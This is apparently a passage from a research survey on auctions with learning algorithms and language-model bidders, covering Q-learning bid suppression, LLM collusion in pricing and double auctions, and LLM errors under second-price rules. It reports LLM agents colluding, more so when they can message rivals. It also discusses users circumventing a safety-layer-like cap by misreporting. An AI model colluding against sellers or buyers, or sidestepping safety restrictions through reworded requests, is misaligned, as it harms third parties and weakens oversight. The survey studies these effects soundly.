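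Suppose the client's valuation is 200. If the client reports it honestly, the model bids 100, the software reduces the bid to 64, and the client earns about 29.0 on average. If the client instead reports 380, the model bids 190, the software reduces the bid to 100, and the client earns 33.3 on average, the highest amount possible.

Dube tried 25 reports between 50 and 650 on every model. Seventeen models bid half of the reported valuation every time, up to a ceiling of 300, and so produced identical results:

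| True valuation | Final bid after an honest report | Expected earnings if honest | Best report tested | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 8.2 | 125 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 54 | 17.3 | 250 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 64 | 29.0 | 375 | 4.32 |
| 250 | 74 | 43.4 | 500 | 8.67 |
| 300 | 84 | 60.5 | 600 | 14.40 |

The mean gain for these models was 5.79, and the other eight had mean gains between 2.24 and 5.77. The lowest gains came from smaller models that bid less accurately, so their clients could control the bids less precisely through their reports.

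Clients also gained from misreporting, by an average of 5.44, in a second-price version that Dube ran on five of the models. Those models bid the reported valuation, so without the cap their clients would have had no reason to misreport. When Dube instead applied a strict maximum of 40 to the original bids, the gain from misreporting fell to zero for all 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 compared with their best bid. An honest client would have been better off with the compressing cap, even though it gives clients a reason to lie. A restriction that removes the incentive to misreport therefore doesn't necessarily serve the user well.

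In another variant, five models could bid only a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the reported valuation. Four models chose a half, which left their clients nothing to gain from a false report. GPT-4o chose three-quarters, which let its clients gain a mean of 9.39 by misreporting. Restricting the agent's choice can therefore keep honest reporting optimal for the client, provided that the agent chooses well.

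The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that language models can find the best bid in a simple auction, and that a cap applied afterwards makes exaggeration profitable. Once a model bids half the value it is told, the result follows by arithmetic, and a one-line program would have given the same 5.79. The agreement of 17 models is therefore evidence that they can do this task, but it adds little support for the theorem, which is already proved.

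Dube also reads the cap as a stand-in for a language model's safety layer, the training and filters that limit what it will do. The experiment provides almost no evidence for that reading, because Dube imposed the cap from outside and no model's own safety behaviour affected the results. The theorem would apply to a real safety layer only if that layer changed the response to an honest request but left the user's preferred result available through a different request. Dube did not test whether any safety layer does this. The economic measure also fits safety layers less well, since a bid cap costs the client money for no stated benefit, whereas a safety restriction may exist to prevent the outcome the user values most. Dube describes the reading as an interpretation and leaves measurements of models' actual refusals to future work.

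## Simulated repeated auctions between bidding algorithms

Theorems about learning bidders cover only algorithms simple enough to analyse. In a simulation, a researcher can program almost any bidder, run a million auctions, then change one setting and run them again. But the outcome can depend on settings that look like technical details. The best-known finding, that simple learning algorithms keep bids in first-price auctions far below the competitive level, depends on several such settings.

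### How Q-learning bids

The two Q-learning bidders that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, for an item worth 1 to each. Each bidder keeps its estimates of what the bids are worth in a table. The entry for bid *b*, *Q*(*b*), assumes that the bidder will make its best-looking bid in all later auctions. After bidding *b* and earning *r*, the bidder updates that entry:

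new *Q*(*b*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*b*) + α × (*r* + γ × the largest entry in the table).

The learning rate α is 0.05, so each new result gets a weight of 5%. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the bidder values a payoff in the next auction at 99% of the same payoff now.

In *optimistic* initialisation, all entries start higher than anything the bidder could earn. For example, they might start at 100, the value of winning every auction for free. If the bidder tries 0.30 and loses, the entry for 0.30 falls to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 99 = 99.95. If it wins, the entry falls to 99.985. Either way, the untried bids now have higher entries, so the bidder tries all of them before it returns to 0.30.

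The probability of a random bid starts at 2.5% and fades. Over a million auctions, this produces only about 125 random bids, nearly all of them in the first 20,000 auctions. The low first-price bids, which averaged 0.24, may therefore have occurred because the bidders stopped exploring too early. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this by running 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1%. The bidders never settled, but they mostly moved among low bids in the first-price auction and mostly bid 0.95 in the second-price auction.

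### Why first-price bids stay low

Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the low bids as a cycle. With their settings, it might run as follows:

1. Both bidders bid 0.30, and each wins half of the auctions. Each earns 0.35 per auction on average, so the entry for 0.30 settles near 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35.
2. Bidder 1 happens to try 0.35, wins every time and switches to it.
3. Bidder 2 now always loses with 0.30, but the entry for that bid shrinks by only 0.05% per loss. If its next-best entry is 32.5, it loses about 150 auctions before it switches.
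4. Bidder 2 tries other bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each bidder wins half of the auctions again but pays more, so the entries for 0.35 sink towards 32.5.
5. Bidder 1's entry for 0.30 is still near 35, because it updates only the bids it places. It goes back to 0.30, and if bidder 2 comes down at about the same time, the cycle starts again.

The auction format matters most when a bidder overshoots in step 4. Suppose bidder 2 jumps to 0.60 while bidder 1 bids 0.35. In a first-price auction, bidder 2 would pay less if it won at 0.40, so it drifts down to one step above its rival, and the two are likely to meet again at a low bid. In a second-price auction, bidder 2 pays 0.35 whether it bids 0.40 or 0.95, so it has no incentive to lower its bid, and the two tend to meet at a high bid.

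Several more simulations support this account over other explanations. Banchio and Skrzypacz had the winner pay a mixture of the two bids. Under this rule, no bid is best regardless of what the rival bids, yet bids reached the competitive level when the mixture was close to the second-price rule. Results changed little when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids, which makes a profitable increase equally easy to find in first-price and second-price auctions. When both bidders started at 0.40 and explored more, second-price bids climbed back up and first-price bids stayed low. Adding an artificial pull towards lower bids produced low bids in the second-price auction as well.

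The bids don't fall to 0.05, because a bidder that tries 0.05 against a randomly chosen bid almost never wins and soon stops bidding it. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added useless bids between −0.3 and 0, 0.05 won more often during early exploration, and the bidders settled on it more often. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

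### Other algorithms and other goals

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then varied the bidding algorithms. They ran each pairing 100 times, for 500,000 auctions each time. They note that two bids of 0.90 are an equilibrium of the first-price auction on this grid, as are two bids of 0.95. When both bid 0.90, each bidder earns 0.10 half of the time. Raising the bid to 0.95 would earn 0.05 every time, which is the same on average.

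Starting the table at 0 instead of 100 moved the bidders from low bids to the equilibrium, with a constant exploration rate in both cases. Keeping the optimistic start of 100 but cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also raised bids close to the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues suggest that large table entries make low bids more stable. This fits the arithmetic of the cycle, because one lost auction barely changes an entry when the discount factor is 0.99.

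Two bidders using EXP3, a relative of multiplicative weights that uses only the results of its own bids, reached the equilibrium quickly. A Q-learner facing an EXP3 bidder also reached it, but more slowly. Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate for each bid from a range consistent with past results and plays the bid with the highest estimate, also converged. Two bidders using UCB1, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of bids it has rarely tried, behaved like the original Q-learners.

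When two different algorithms bid against each other, the most likely case in a real market, low bids were the exception. Bichler and colleagues conclude that such pairs always converge to the equilibrium, but in their own results UCB1 and a simple algorithm called ε-greedy ended below it against some Q-learners. A seller facing several vendors' software still has less reason to fear low bids than one facing copies of the same program.

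Their other result doesn't depend on any failure to learn. Advertising firms often judge bidding software by return on investment, which Bichler and colleagues model as (*v* − *p*)/*p* for an item worth *v* that costs *p*. A bidder with this goal should still bid its valuation in a second-price auction, but it shades much more in a first-price auction, because winning at a very low price gives an enormous return. With two bidders, valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, the equilibrium first-price bid is

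*v*/(1 − ln 0.05 + ln *v*).

A bidder with a valuation of 1 therefore bids 0.25, half of what a profit-maximising bidder would bid. The formula implies average revenue of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 in a second-price auction. In simulations with three bidders, EXP3 bidders learned the corresponding equilibrium, and the gap shrank as competition increased. However, the formula averages the returns from individual auctions, and an advertiser who instead compares a campaign's total value with its total cost would have less reason to chase a few extremely cheap wins.

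### Number of bidders, budgets and format

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reports six factorial experiments, which set each factor to one of two or three levels and run many combinations. Comparing the average results at each level shows the factor's effect. The two Q-learning experiments used fixed and changing valuations. Two more used *contextual bandits*, which learn which bid pays best given information such as the current valuation but ignore later auctions. The last two used pacing software, which adjusts bids to spread a budget over 1,000 auctions and then starts again with a new budget.

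| Bidding software | Runs | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference | Most influential factor and its effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed valuations | 1,024 | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% | Four bidders instead of two: 21% |
| Q-learning, changing valuations | 192 | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% | Four bidders instead of two: 24% |
| LinUCB bandit | 768 | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% | Four bidders instead of two: 57% |
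| Thompson sampling bandit | 192 | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% | Four bidders instead of two: 21% |
| Multiplicative pacing | 512 | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% | Fourfold budget: 94% |
| Proportional-integral pacing | 512 | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% | Fourfold budget: 72% |

Revenue is per auction in the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two. The effects in the last column are percentages of each experiment's average revenue. The 0.8% difference in the first row is not statistically significant.

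The number of bidders or the size of their budgets mattered more than the auction format in every experiment. Part of this would happen even without learning. Under standard auction theory, if valuations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from two rational bidders to four raises revenue from 1/3 to 3/5, an increase equal to 57% of the average of those two figures. The effect among the LinUCB bidders was almost exactly the same size. Budgets also limit revenue directly, since bidders can't spend more than they have.

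Rawat's conclusion that the algorithms' own settings hardly matter is too strong for the first experiment, where raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 11%, the second-largest effect. The coefficients imply a drop of about 16% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions. This is consistent with Bichler and colleagues' concern about patient Q-learners in particular.

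Under pacing, first-price auctions earn the seller more than second-price auctions. The pacing rules themselves seem to account for much of this difference. In the multiplicative version, a profit-maximising bidder follows the budget rule described earlier and bids *v*/(1 + μ) in both formats. If the budget is ample, μ falls to almost zero and the bidder bids nearly its full valuation. This is the right bid in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction it gives almost all the profit to the seller.

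Rawat's coefficients fit this explanation. With profit-maximising bidders, first-price auctions earned about 730 more per 1,000 auctions. With bidders that maximised the value they bought within a budget, the difference was only about 3, because these bidders raise their bids until they spend their budgets in either format. In the proportional-integral version, which adjusts bids according to the accumulated gap between planned and actual spending, the first-price advantage was about 1,700 with large budgets and 130 with small ones. Pacing software that also learned to shade its first-price bids could erase much of this advantage.

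### Why second-price bidding looks honest here

Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulated bidders learn to bid 0.95 in second-price auctions, while Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a losing bidder using multiplicative weights bids below its valuation indefinitely. The difference is most likely because the simulated bidders both have a valuation of 1 and can bid no higher than just below that value. If one bids 0.95 and the other 0.60, the loser can raise its bid to 0.95, win half of the auctions and gain 0.025 per auction on average. This small gain gives the loser a lasting reason to bid more, which Kolumbus and Nisan's lower-valuation bidder lacks.

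Banchio and Skrzypacz set the highest allowed bid below the bidders' shared valuation of 1 so that indifference between bids would not drive their results. If bids of 1 were allowed and one bidder bid 1, the other would earn nothing whether it bid 0.60, 0.95 or 1.

Rawat's grid does run from 0 to 1, and second-price bidding looks much less honest there. In the experiment with fixed valuations, the coefficients imply average second-price revenue of about 0.70 with two bidders, below the 0.76 from first-price auctions. With four bidders, second-price revenue is higher, at about 0.93 compared with 0.88, so the average difference between formats is negligible. Rawat also varied the reserve price, the starting values and what the bidders remember, so the comparison with Banchio and Skrzypacz doesn't isolate the effect of the grid.

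Exploration probably also helps. The optimistic start makes both bidders try every bid, so each can learn what high bids earn before its rival's bids settle. A long exploration phase plays a similar role in Feng and colleagues' theorem. Differences in feedback can't explain the honest second-price bids, because the Q-learners see only their own results, less than Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders see.

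Banchio and Skrzypacz did not simulate unequal valuations, and they call asymmetry the most interesting open question. Running their bidders with valuations of 1 and 0.5 would test this explanation directly.

### Language models in repeated auctions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into the same first-price setting, with two bidders who shared a fixed valuation *v*. Before each bid, the model received its instructions, the results of up to 100 recent auctions and its own notes from the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies, with no mention of cooperation. One version added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the bidder wins, while the other added that higher bids make winning more likely.

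Fish and colleagues ran each version 12 times for 300 auctions. With the reminder about lower payments, each bidder earned an average profit of 0.115*v* per auction, which implies an average price of about 0.77*v*. With the reminder about winning, the profit was 0.006*v* and the price about 0.99*v*. The Q-learners kept prices far lower, at 0.24, but needed many thousands of auctions to reach that level. An advertiser might write the one-sentence reminder about lower payments without thinking about rivals, but it reduced the seller's revenue by nearly a quarter.

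The auction data are from March 2024, and the model is long out of date. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to repeat their main experiment, in which two firms set prices for competing products. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the competitive equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist. More capable models can still keep prices above the competitive level, but this replication did not include the auction.

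Language models have also traded in a *continuous double auction*, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger. Mixing models in a group of sellers did not always reduce collusion, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than GPT-4.1 did.

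Work on price-setting agents also provides little evidence that mixing different language models prevents collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in model size can strengthen collusion, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. In contrast, most of Bichler and colleagues' mixed pairs of learning algorithms reached the competitive level. One possible reason for the difference is that language models share much of their training text, including what people have written about price wars.

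Evidence is mixed on whether telling models not to collude works. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that an instruction to avoid collusion greatly reduced it in most settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an enforcement mechanism did.

### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display-advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated a version of this policy 500 times. After each auction, their bidders used this information to calculate what every bid would have earned and updated their estimates for all bids, which Banchio and Skrzypacz call *synchronous* updating. First-price bids rose to about 0.90, and the low-bid cycle disappeared.

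This follows from the update rule, which adds the same amount for future earnings, γ times the largest entry, to every entry when a bidder updates them all at once. That amount cancels out when the bidder compares two bids, so the comparison depends only on what each bid would have earned recently. In step 5 of the cycle, bidder 1 returned to 0.30 because its entry for that bid was out of date. With synchronous updating, that entry falls behind those for winning bids as soon as the rival bids 0.35, because 0.30 would now lose every auction.

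Later results suggest the remedy is less dependable. In Rawat's experiment with fixed valuations, synchronous updating was associated with lower revenue, about 9% lower overall and 4% lower in first-price auctions. Rawat does not explain why this differs from Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. The GPT-4 bidders also learned the lowest winning bid after every auction, but under one set of instructions they still bid well below their valuation.

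Disclosure might even backfire. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders could switch to software that remembers recent bids and use the published figures to coordinate, for instance by taking turns to win. Rawat's Q-learning experiments offer a rough test, because some bidders remembered the previous winning bid. Auctions with these bidders earned about 4% more than auctions without them when valuations were fixed, but about 22% less when valuations changed. The drop isn't necessarily due to coordination, since a bidder that keeps a separate set of estimates for each remembered bid also has less experience with each one.

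A platform can publish the winning bid but can't control how advertisers' software uses it. The case for publishing the winning bid is strongest when bidders use it only to work out what they would have earned with different bids.

### Collusion, failed learning or budgeting

Researchers disagree about whether to call these low bids collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz use "tacit collusion" for outcomes that earn the seller less than the equilibrium of a single auction. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion similarly broadly, as any outcome better for the colluding side than competition would allow, produced by learning algorithms not designed to collude. Bichler and colleagues object that an algorithm that fails to find the equilibrium automatically lowers revenue, so it can look collusive when it isn't. Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" instead of "collusion".

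In the stricter sense, collusion means that bidders keep their bids low because they expect rivals to punish higher ones. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners can't do this, because they keep no record of what the rival did. The difference between auction formats also suggests that the low bids are not deliberate collusion. Two patient bidders could take turns winning, with the winner bidding 0.95 and the other 0.05. In a second-price auction, the winner would pay only 0.05, and the other bidder could not profitably break the arrangement, because it would have to pay 0.95 to win. This scheme is easier to sustain in second-price auctions, yet the simulated bids were low only in first-price auctions.

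Regret helps distinguish failed learning from sensible bid shading. When both Q-learners bid 0.30, each earns 0.35 per auction, but either could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35 if its rival still bid 0.30. A low-regret algorithm would not pass up that gain for long. But "failed learning" doesn't fully describe the Q-learners' behavior, because their estimates are correct that both earned more at 0.30 than at 0.35. A high discount factor leads them to bid according to those estimates, and cutting it to 0.25 raises their bids.

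Tight budgets can produce the same low revenue as collusion. A bidder that can afford only a quarter of what it would like to buy has to bid low or run out of money early, and it would gain nothing by raising all its bids. Bichler and colleagues' return-on-investment bidders also pay little while responding optimally to their rivals. A seller who mistook either case for collusion might change the auction format or publish more information, but neither would change the bidders' budgets or goals. To rule these cases out, an investigator needs to know the bidders' budgets and goals as well as their bids.

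The clearest evidence of retaliation comes from pricing experiments. Fish and colleagues found that when a rival set a low price, their language-model firms kept their own prices low for several periods, though the response weakened over time. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with advice to avoid a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. An equivalent auction test would replace a bidder's reasoning with advice to avoid a bidding war and check whether its bids fell.

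## Experiments with language models bidding in single auctions

A language model can read the rules of an auction and bid once, whereas a learning algorithm has to try many bids to find out what each one earns. An experimenter can therefore compare a model's first bid with the best bid, which in a second-price auction is the valuation the experimenter assigned. Most older models bid below their valuation. Several newer ones bid almost exactly their valuation, but one of them made large errors when researchers reworded the rules.

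### How people bid

People, by contrast, tend to bid too high. In the second-price auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin reported in 1993, 67% of participants' bids were above their valuations, 27% were equal to them and 6% were below. In first-price auctions, people also shade their bids below their valuations by less than the equilibrium requires.

Participants in Li's experiments bid honestly more often in an ascending clock auction (about two-thirds of bids) than in a sealed second-price auction (about half). In 2022 Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch examined the clock's features separately. Watching the price rise and learning when rivals left both improved bidding, but the chance to decide step by step had no significant further effect. Merely describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock also made people more honest.

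In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned these and other published results into a common benchmark for language models. They measure the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically best one, as a percentage of the average best bid. If the best bids average 20 and the actual bids differ from them by 2 on average, the deviation is 10%. The original studies published averages and frequencies instead of individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids from those statistics. They consider the human figures reliable enough for ranking auction formats but not for measuring exact differences.

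### Which human patterns recur

The September 2026 version of the study covers five models and seven auction formats. Three copies of the same model competed in each auction. The prompt gave each copy the rules, a valuation and an instruction to maximise its expected profit from its only chance to bid.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
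| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| First-price, independent valuations | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 14.8% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Second-price, related valuations | 9.3% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8% | – | 0.5% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Second-price, independent valuations | 5.6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
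| Clock, rivals' exits visible | 3.5% | – | 0.8% | – | 5.7% | – |

With a *common value*, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. Both clock auctions used *related* valuations, which have a shared part and an individual part. A dash marks fewer than ten usable bids.

The models' errors often differ from people's in size and direction. In second-price auctions with independent valuations, 81% of the GPT-4o bids that differed from the valuation by more than 2% were too low, as were all such bids from Gemini. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid, as people do.

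GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash nevertheless do worst in roughly the same formats as people. If common-value auctions are excluded, GPT-4o's errors put eight of the ten possible pairs of formats in the same order as people's errors do. All three models make larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, and smaller errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions wherever there is enough data. The errors of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, put the sealed-bid formats in the reverse order.

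Part of this agreement could arise without any human-like reasoning. A bidder that ignored the payment rule and always bid 90% of its valuation would bid 10% below the best bid in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction with three bidders, it would bid 35% above the equilibrium bid, which is two-thirds of its valuation. First-price auctions would then look harder only because 90% is further from the equilibrium bid. The comparison between clock auctions and sealed second-price auctions is better evidence, because the best strategy is the same in both.

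GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when valuations were private. In the clock auctions it gave the best strategy but never worked through the price steps, so the researchers recorded no bids. It also made substantial errors in the common-value auctions. In such auctions, the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value, and a bidder who doesn't allow for this overpays, an error called the *winner's curse*. For all five models, as for people, the deviation was larger under first-price rules.

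Shah and colleagues also described the sealed second-price auction as a clock, telling each model to treat its bid as the price at which it would automatically drop out. GPT-4o's deviation fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and Claude's fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%. But Claude's share of bids within 2% of the valuation dropped from 28% to 7%, because under the new description it consistently bid slightly too low instead of making a mixture of errors. Gemini's deviation rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. So a description that helps people doesn't reliably help a model, especially one that already bids fairly well.

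Another experiment examined when GPT-4o bidders reveal what they are willing to pay. It used an auction modelled on eBay, where each bidder sets a maximum and the platform raises the current bid only as far as needed. In 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, the winner made its decisive bid in the last of ten periods. This happened in only 2 of 30 auctions where a late bid would extend the deadline. Field studies had found the same difference between eBay auctions, which closed at a fixed time, and early Amazon auctions, which extended the deadline.

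Shah and colleagues propose using language models to screen auction designs before testing them on people. More capable models may be less suitable for this. GPT-5-mini, for example, makes too few errors in private-value auctions to show which format people would find harder.

### Correcting the underbidding

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve the models' bids instead of predicting people's. Their auctions also had three bidders, each with a valuation drawn independently from the whole numbers between 0 and 49. For the four older models they tested, the average gap between bid and valuation, in dollars, was:

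| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

These averages understate Claude's errors because its overbids and underbids partly cancel out. Some sealed bids differed from the valuation by $10 to $20, and errors that large mostly disappeared in the clock auction. Bidders could not see when rivals dropped out, so the clock's advantage didn't come from extra information about them.

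An auction platform may not want to replace sealed bids with a clock auction. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the sealed bid and tried twenty changes to the accompanying text. The table gives the average absolute error in dollars for eight of these changes.

| Change to the text | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Set out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses ("payoff tree") | 3.20 | 1.29 |
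| State that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays ("payoff safety") | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| State that all bidders are rational and all know this | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| Ask for the worst case of each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Ask what the opponents will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Ask what the opponents expect this bidder to do | 3.16 | 3.87 |
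| Tell the model to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The payoff tree helped most. It stated the fact that makes honesty the best strategy, whereas the model had to work that fact out from the worst-case text. The payoff tree and the safety statement both reduced the average error in all four models. Each result is statistically significant on its own but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold after correcting for the twenty texts tested. With only four models, it is also uncertain how well the improvement would generalize to others.

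Asking the models what their opponents would bid increased the bidding error in all four, even though a bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to predict opponents' bids. The question also raised the share of written plans that discussed opponents' behaviour from 28% to 43%. Asking what opponents expected raised the share to 51%, but its effect on bids was not significant after correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models bid further below their valuations when they think about competition.

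However, a prompt can mention rivals without increasing the error. The text about shared rationality included the question of whether all rational bidders would settle on one strategy. It reduced the error and also the share of plans that discussed rivals, which fell to 12%. Increases in error seem to come from prompting the model to forecast particular bids, which gives it a reason to respond to them.

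### A first-price habit

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the plans suggest that much of the underbidding comes from using a first-price strategy in a second-price auction. For example, one GPT-4o bidder with a valuation of $34 planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90.

This kind of reasoning was the main theme of 63% of Gemini's plans for second-price auctions, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Gemma more often wrote about avoiding overpayment, and its largest errors came from plans that didn't base the bid on the valuation at all. Across the four models, bids that followed such plans averaged $4.84 below the valuation.

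Zhu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o under three payment rules to check whether it adjusted its bids:

| Payment rule | Plans that state an intention to shade | Average bid as a share of valuation | Equilibrium bid with three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the highest bid | 66% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | 68% | 0.88 | 1 |
| Winner pays the third-highest bid | 60% | 0.88 | 2 |

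The equilibrium bid triples from the first rule to the third, but GPT-4o's average bid hardly changes. Zhu and colleagues describe its approach as first-price reasoning applied to the wrong auction. But it would be a poor strategy even in a first-price auction, because a bidder who offers $33.90 for an item worth $34 can gain at most ten cents. The bids fit a vague rule of staying a little below the valuation better than they fit a correct solution to the first-price auction.

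The texts that improved bids didn't improve the explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its point that the bid decides only whether the bidder wins. The share that correctly stated the payment rule barely changed, going from 3.9% to 2.8%. The request for worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2% to 43% but didn't change the bids.

These percentages come from a keyword search, which could have missed explanations phrased in unexpected words. A language model that labelled a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with the search's broad categories, but it also found that few plans (2.7%) explained why honest bidding is safe. The plans also aren't a complete record of how a model reached its bid.

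When a plan named an amount, that amount closely predicted the actual bid, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 in each model. An operator who reads the plan will therefore usually know what the agent is about to bid, but can't tell from a plausible explanation whether the bid is right. To check that, the operator has to compare the bid with the valuation.

### Newer models and a reworded rule

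In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report the same tests on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary description of the sealed second-price auction, the average error across the four models was three cents, so the payoff tree and the safety statement could reduce it very little. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had an average error of zero, to the nearest cent, across all the sealed-bid tests.

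A formal argument that honest bidding is best was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any older model.

The exception was the "price to win" description, in which a bidder's price is the highest bid placed by anyone else, and the bidder wins and pays that price if their own bid is higher. This accurately describes a second-price auction without using the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but its average error under this one was $8.70.

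In 145 of the plans, Claude Sonnet 5 mistakenly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the valuation when there are three bidders. Always following this formula would produce bids that are a third too low, or about $8.20 too low on average with valuations from 0 to 49. The size of the model's error therefore suggests that nearly all of its bids under the new wording followed the formula. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error also rose, from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

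This failure is harder to notice than the older models' vague talk of profit margins, because the derivation is correct for a first-price auction and a reader would see the mistake only by checking it against the actual rule. The failure also means that testing a model with one standard description of the rules can't establish that it will bid honestly on a platform that explains its rules differently. None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

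### Counting exact bids

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (August 2026) compared two Llama models in a sealed second-price auction with three bidders. The winning bid exactly matched the bidder's valuation in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The bidder with the highest valuation won every time with both models, so checking only who won would not have revealed the difference.

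But the count makes the smaller model's bidding look worse than it was. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than 1 below the valuation. Albayaydh and Zhao give an example with valuations of 40, 65 and 90. If the other two bidders are honest, the bidder with the valuation of 90 wins with any bid from 75 to 100, pays 65 and earns 25, so the smaller model's inexact bids would not have reduced its profit in that auction.

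The experiment is also narrow. Albayaydh and Zhao analysed only winning bids, and apparently a single valuation, since Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. A model that always repeated the number in its prompt would have passed. Both models belong to the Llama family and ran on the same hosting service. Measurement error can also look like misreporting, as it did in the first run, when the software sometimes read a number from Llama 4 Scout's reasoning as its bid. The researchers fixed the fault and repeated the test.

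The information a bidder receives can also affect how honestly it bids. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) ran second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders. In some auctions, the auctioneer told each bidder its exact valuation, while in others it told some bidders only whether they were in a high or low group. The vaguer messages disrupted honest bidding, as bidders adjusted to where they seemed to stand among their competitors. Adding the group's average valuation made bids more stable. A bidder who knows only its group has to estimate its own valuation, so some of the difference could reflect poor estimates rather than misreporting.

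Yin's bidders didn't mention their competitors' valuations or strategies when they explained their bids. In a second-price auction, that might mean they understood that rivals don't affect the best bid, or that they hadn't considered rivals at all. Yin couldn't tell which, and suggested trying a first-price auction. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o's bids barely changed under different payment rules, which makes real understanding less likely.

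### Mistakes or strategy

Underbidding in a single second-price auction gains a bidder nothing, but a small underbid reduces its expected profit very little. Suppose a bidder with a valuation of $34 faces two honest rivals whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $49. Honest bidding earns about $5.46 on average. A bid of $33.90 reduces this by about a hundredth of a cent, because a rival's bid rarely falls in the ten-cent gap. Underbidding by $5.30, Gemma's average, costs about 36 cents, or 6.5% of the expected profit.

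The experiments give little sign that the models underbid to benefit the bidders as a group, though underbidding could still have that effect. If all three bid $5.30 too little, the same bidder usually wins and pays the seller $5.30 less. But in their plans, the models wrote about profit margins and overpayment. A group that wanted to keep the price down could also have dropped out of the clock auction early, with the same effect on the price, yet most of the underbidding disappeared in that format. The safety statement also reduced underbidding, although it gave the models no new reason to compete.

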